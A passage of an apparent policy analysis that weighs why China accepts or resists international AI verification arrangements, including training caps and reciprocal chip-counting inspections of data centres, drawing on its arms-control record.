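China accepts some foreign inspections, so it does not treat cyber sovereignty as an absolute rule. Under a looser version of the doctrine, China would insist on consent and equal terms. That fits its bargaining over the nuclear test ban and its objection to a tracking device designed in Washington, but it is weak evidence of the doctrine's influence because other powerful states also insist on consent. In the Shenzhen declaration, Trump joined Xi and Putin in calling the principle of state consent "of paramount importance". The passage is about the International Criminal Court and similar bodies, but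 it shows that Washington also invokes consent against outside authority. Nor does the doctrine easily explain why China declined to sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which gave foreigners no access to Chinese models.

A country that wants to catch up has reason to accept commitments that leave its companies free to advance and to resist those that preserve another country's lead. China's nuclear policy shows a similar pattern. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. China signed the test ban in September 1996, two months after its last nuclear test. In AI, this explanation fits China's acceptance of the incident channel, which slows no one's development, and perhaps its absence from a Seoul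 statement about working towards common risk thresholds.

It is less clear whether China's wish to catch up would lead it to accept a training cap. A cap that both countries obeyed would stop the United States from moving further ahead, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China might therefore gain from a cap if it trusted the checks on compliance. It would gain much less if American companies could keep using models they had trained before the cap took effect.

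If Beijing fears espionage, it will probably bargain hard over what inspectors see, even when the rules are the same for every country. This fits China's record in arms control, where it kept military sites out of nuclear safeguards and bargained hard over test-ban inspections. Inspectors counting chips in Chinese AI data centres might also find smuggled Nvidia processors, and Washington could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers, so Beijing would probably demand a rule against using inspection data to enforce export controls.

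The audit agreement is harder to reconcile with fear of espionage, because China handed over complete work papers under the threat of delisting. That fear also cannot explain China's caution about texts that involve no access. The United States has similar fears. TAG24 reports that in 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, so it would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory.

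If the main obstacle is the lack of a reciprocal offer, China should be willing to negotiate once it receives one. The public record fits this explanation, because the incident channel requires no inspections and the chip bill covers only American exports. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators also kept export controls, where China most wanted a concession, out of the discussion of the incident channel. However, Beijing could have made an offer too, which weakens this explanation. It put forward its own monitoring plan in the test ban talks but has proposed nothing comparable for AI.

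An American offer might also fail to convince China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise to respect their sovereignty would help only if the United States would later be worse off breaking it than keeping it. That is doubtful if AI has by then given the United States overwhelming power, and a later president may have different aims. Patell and Guest think rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure whether AI can bring such power.

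A small reciprocal offer would test the explanations. Each country could let the other count the chips in one declared data centre. Inspectors would have no access to code or models, and the deal would not cap training. This would satisfy the doctrine and leave China free to catch up. If China accepted the principle but argued about escorts, cameras and serial numbers, that would point to fear of espionage. A flat refusal would count against the view that China is only waiting for an offer. Trump and Xi could raise the idea in December, when they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times.
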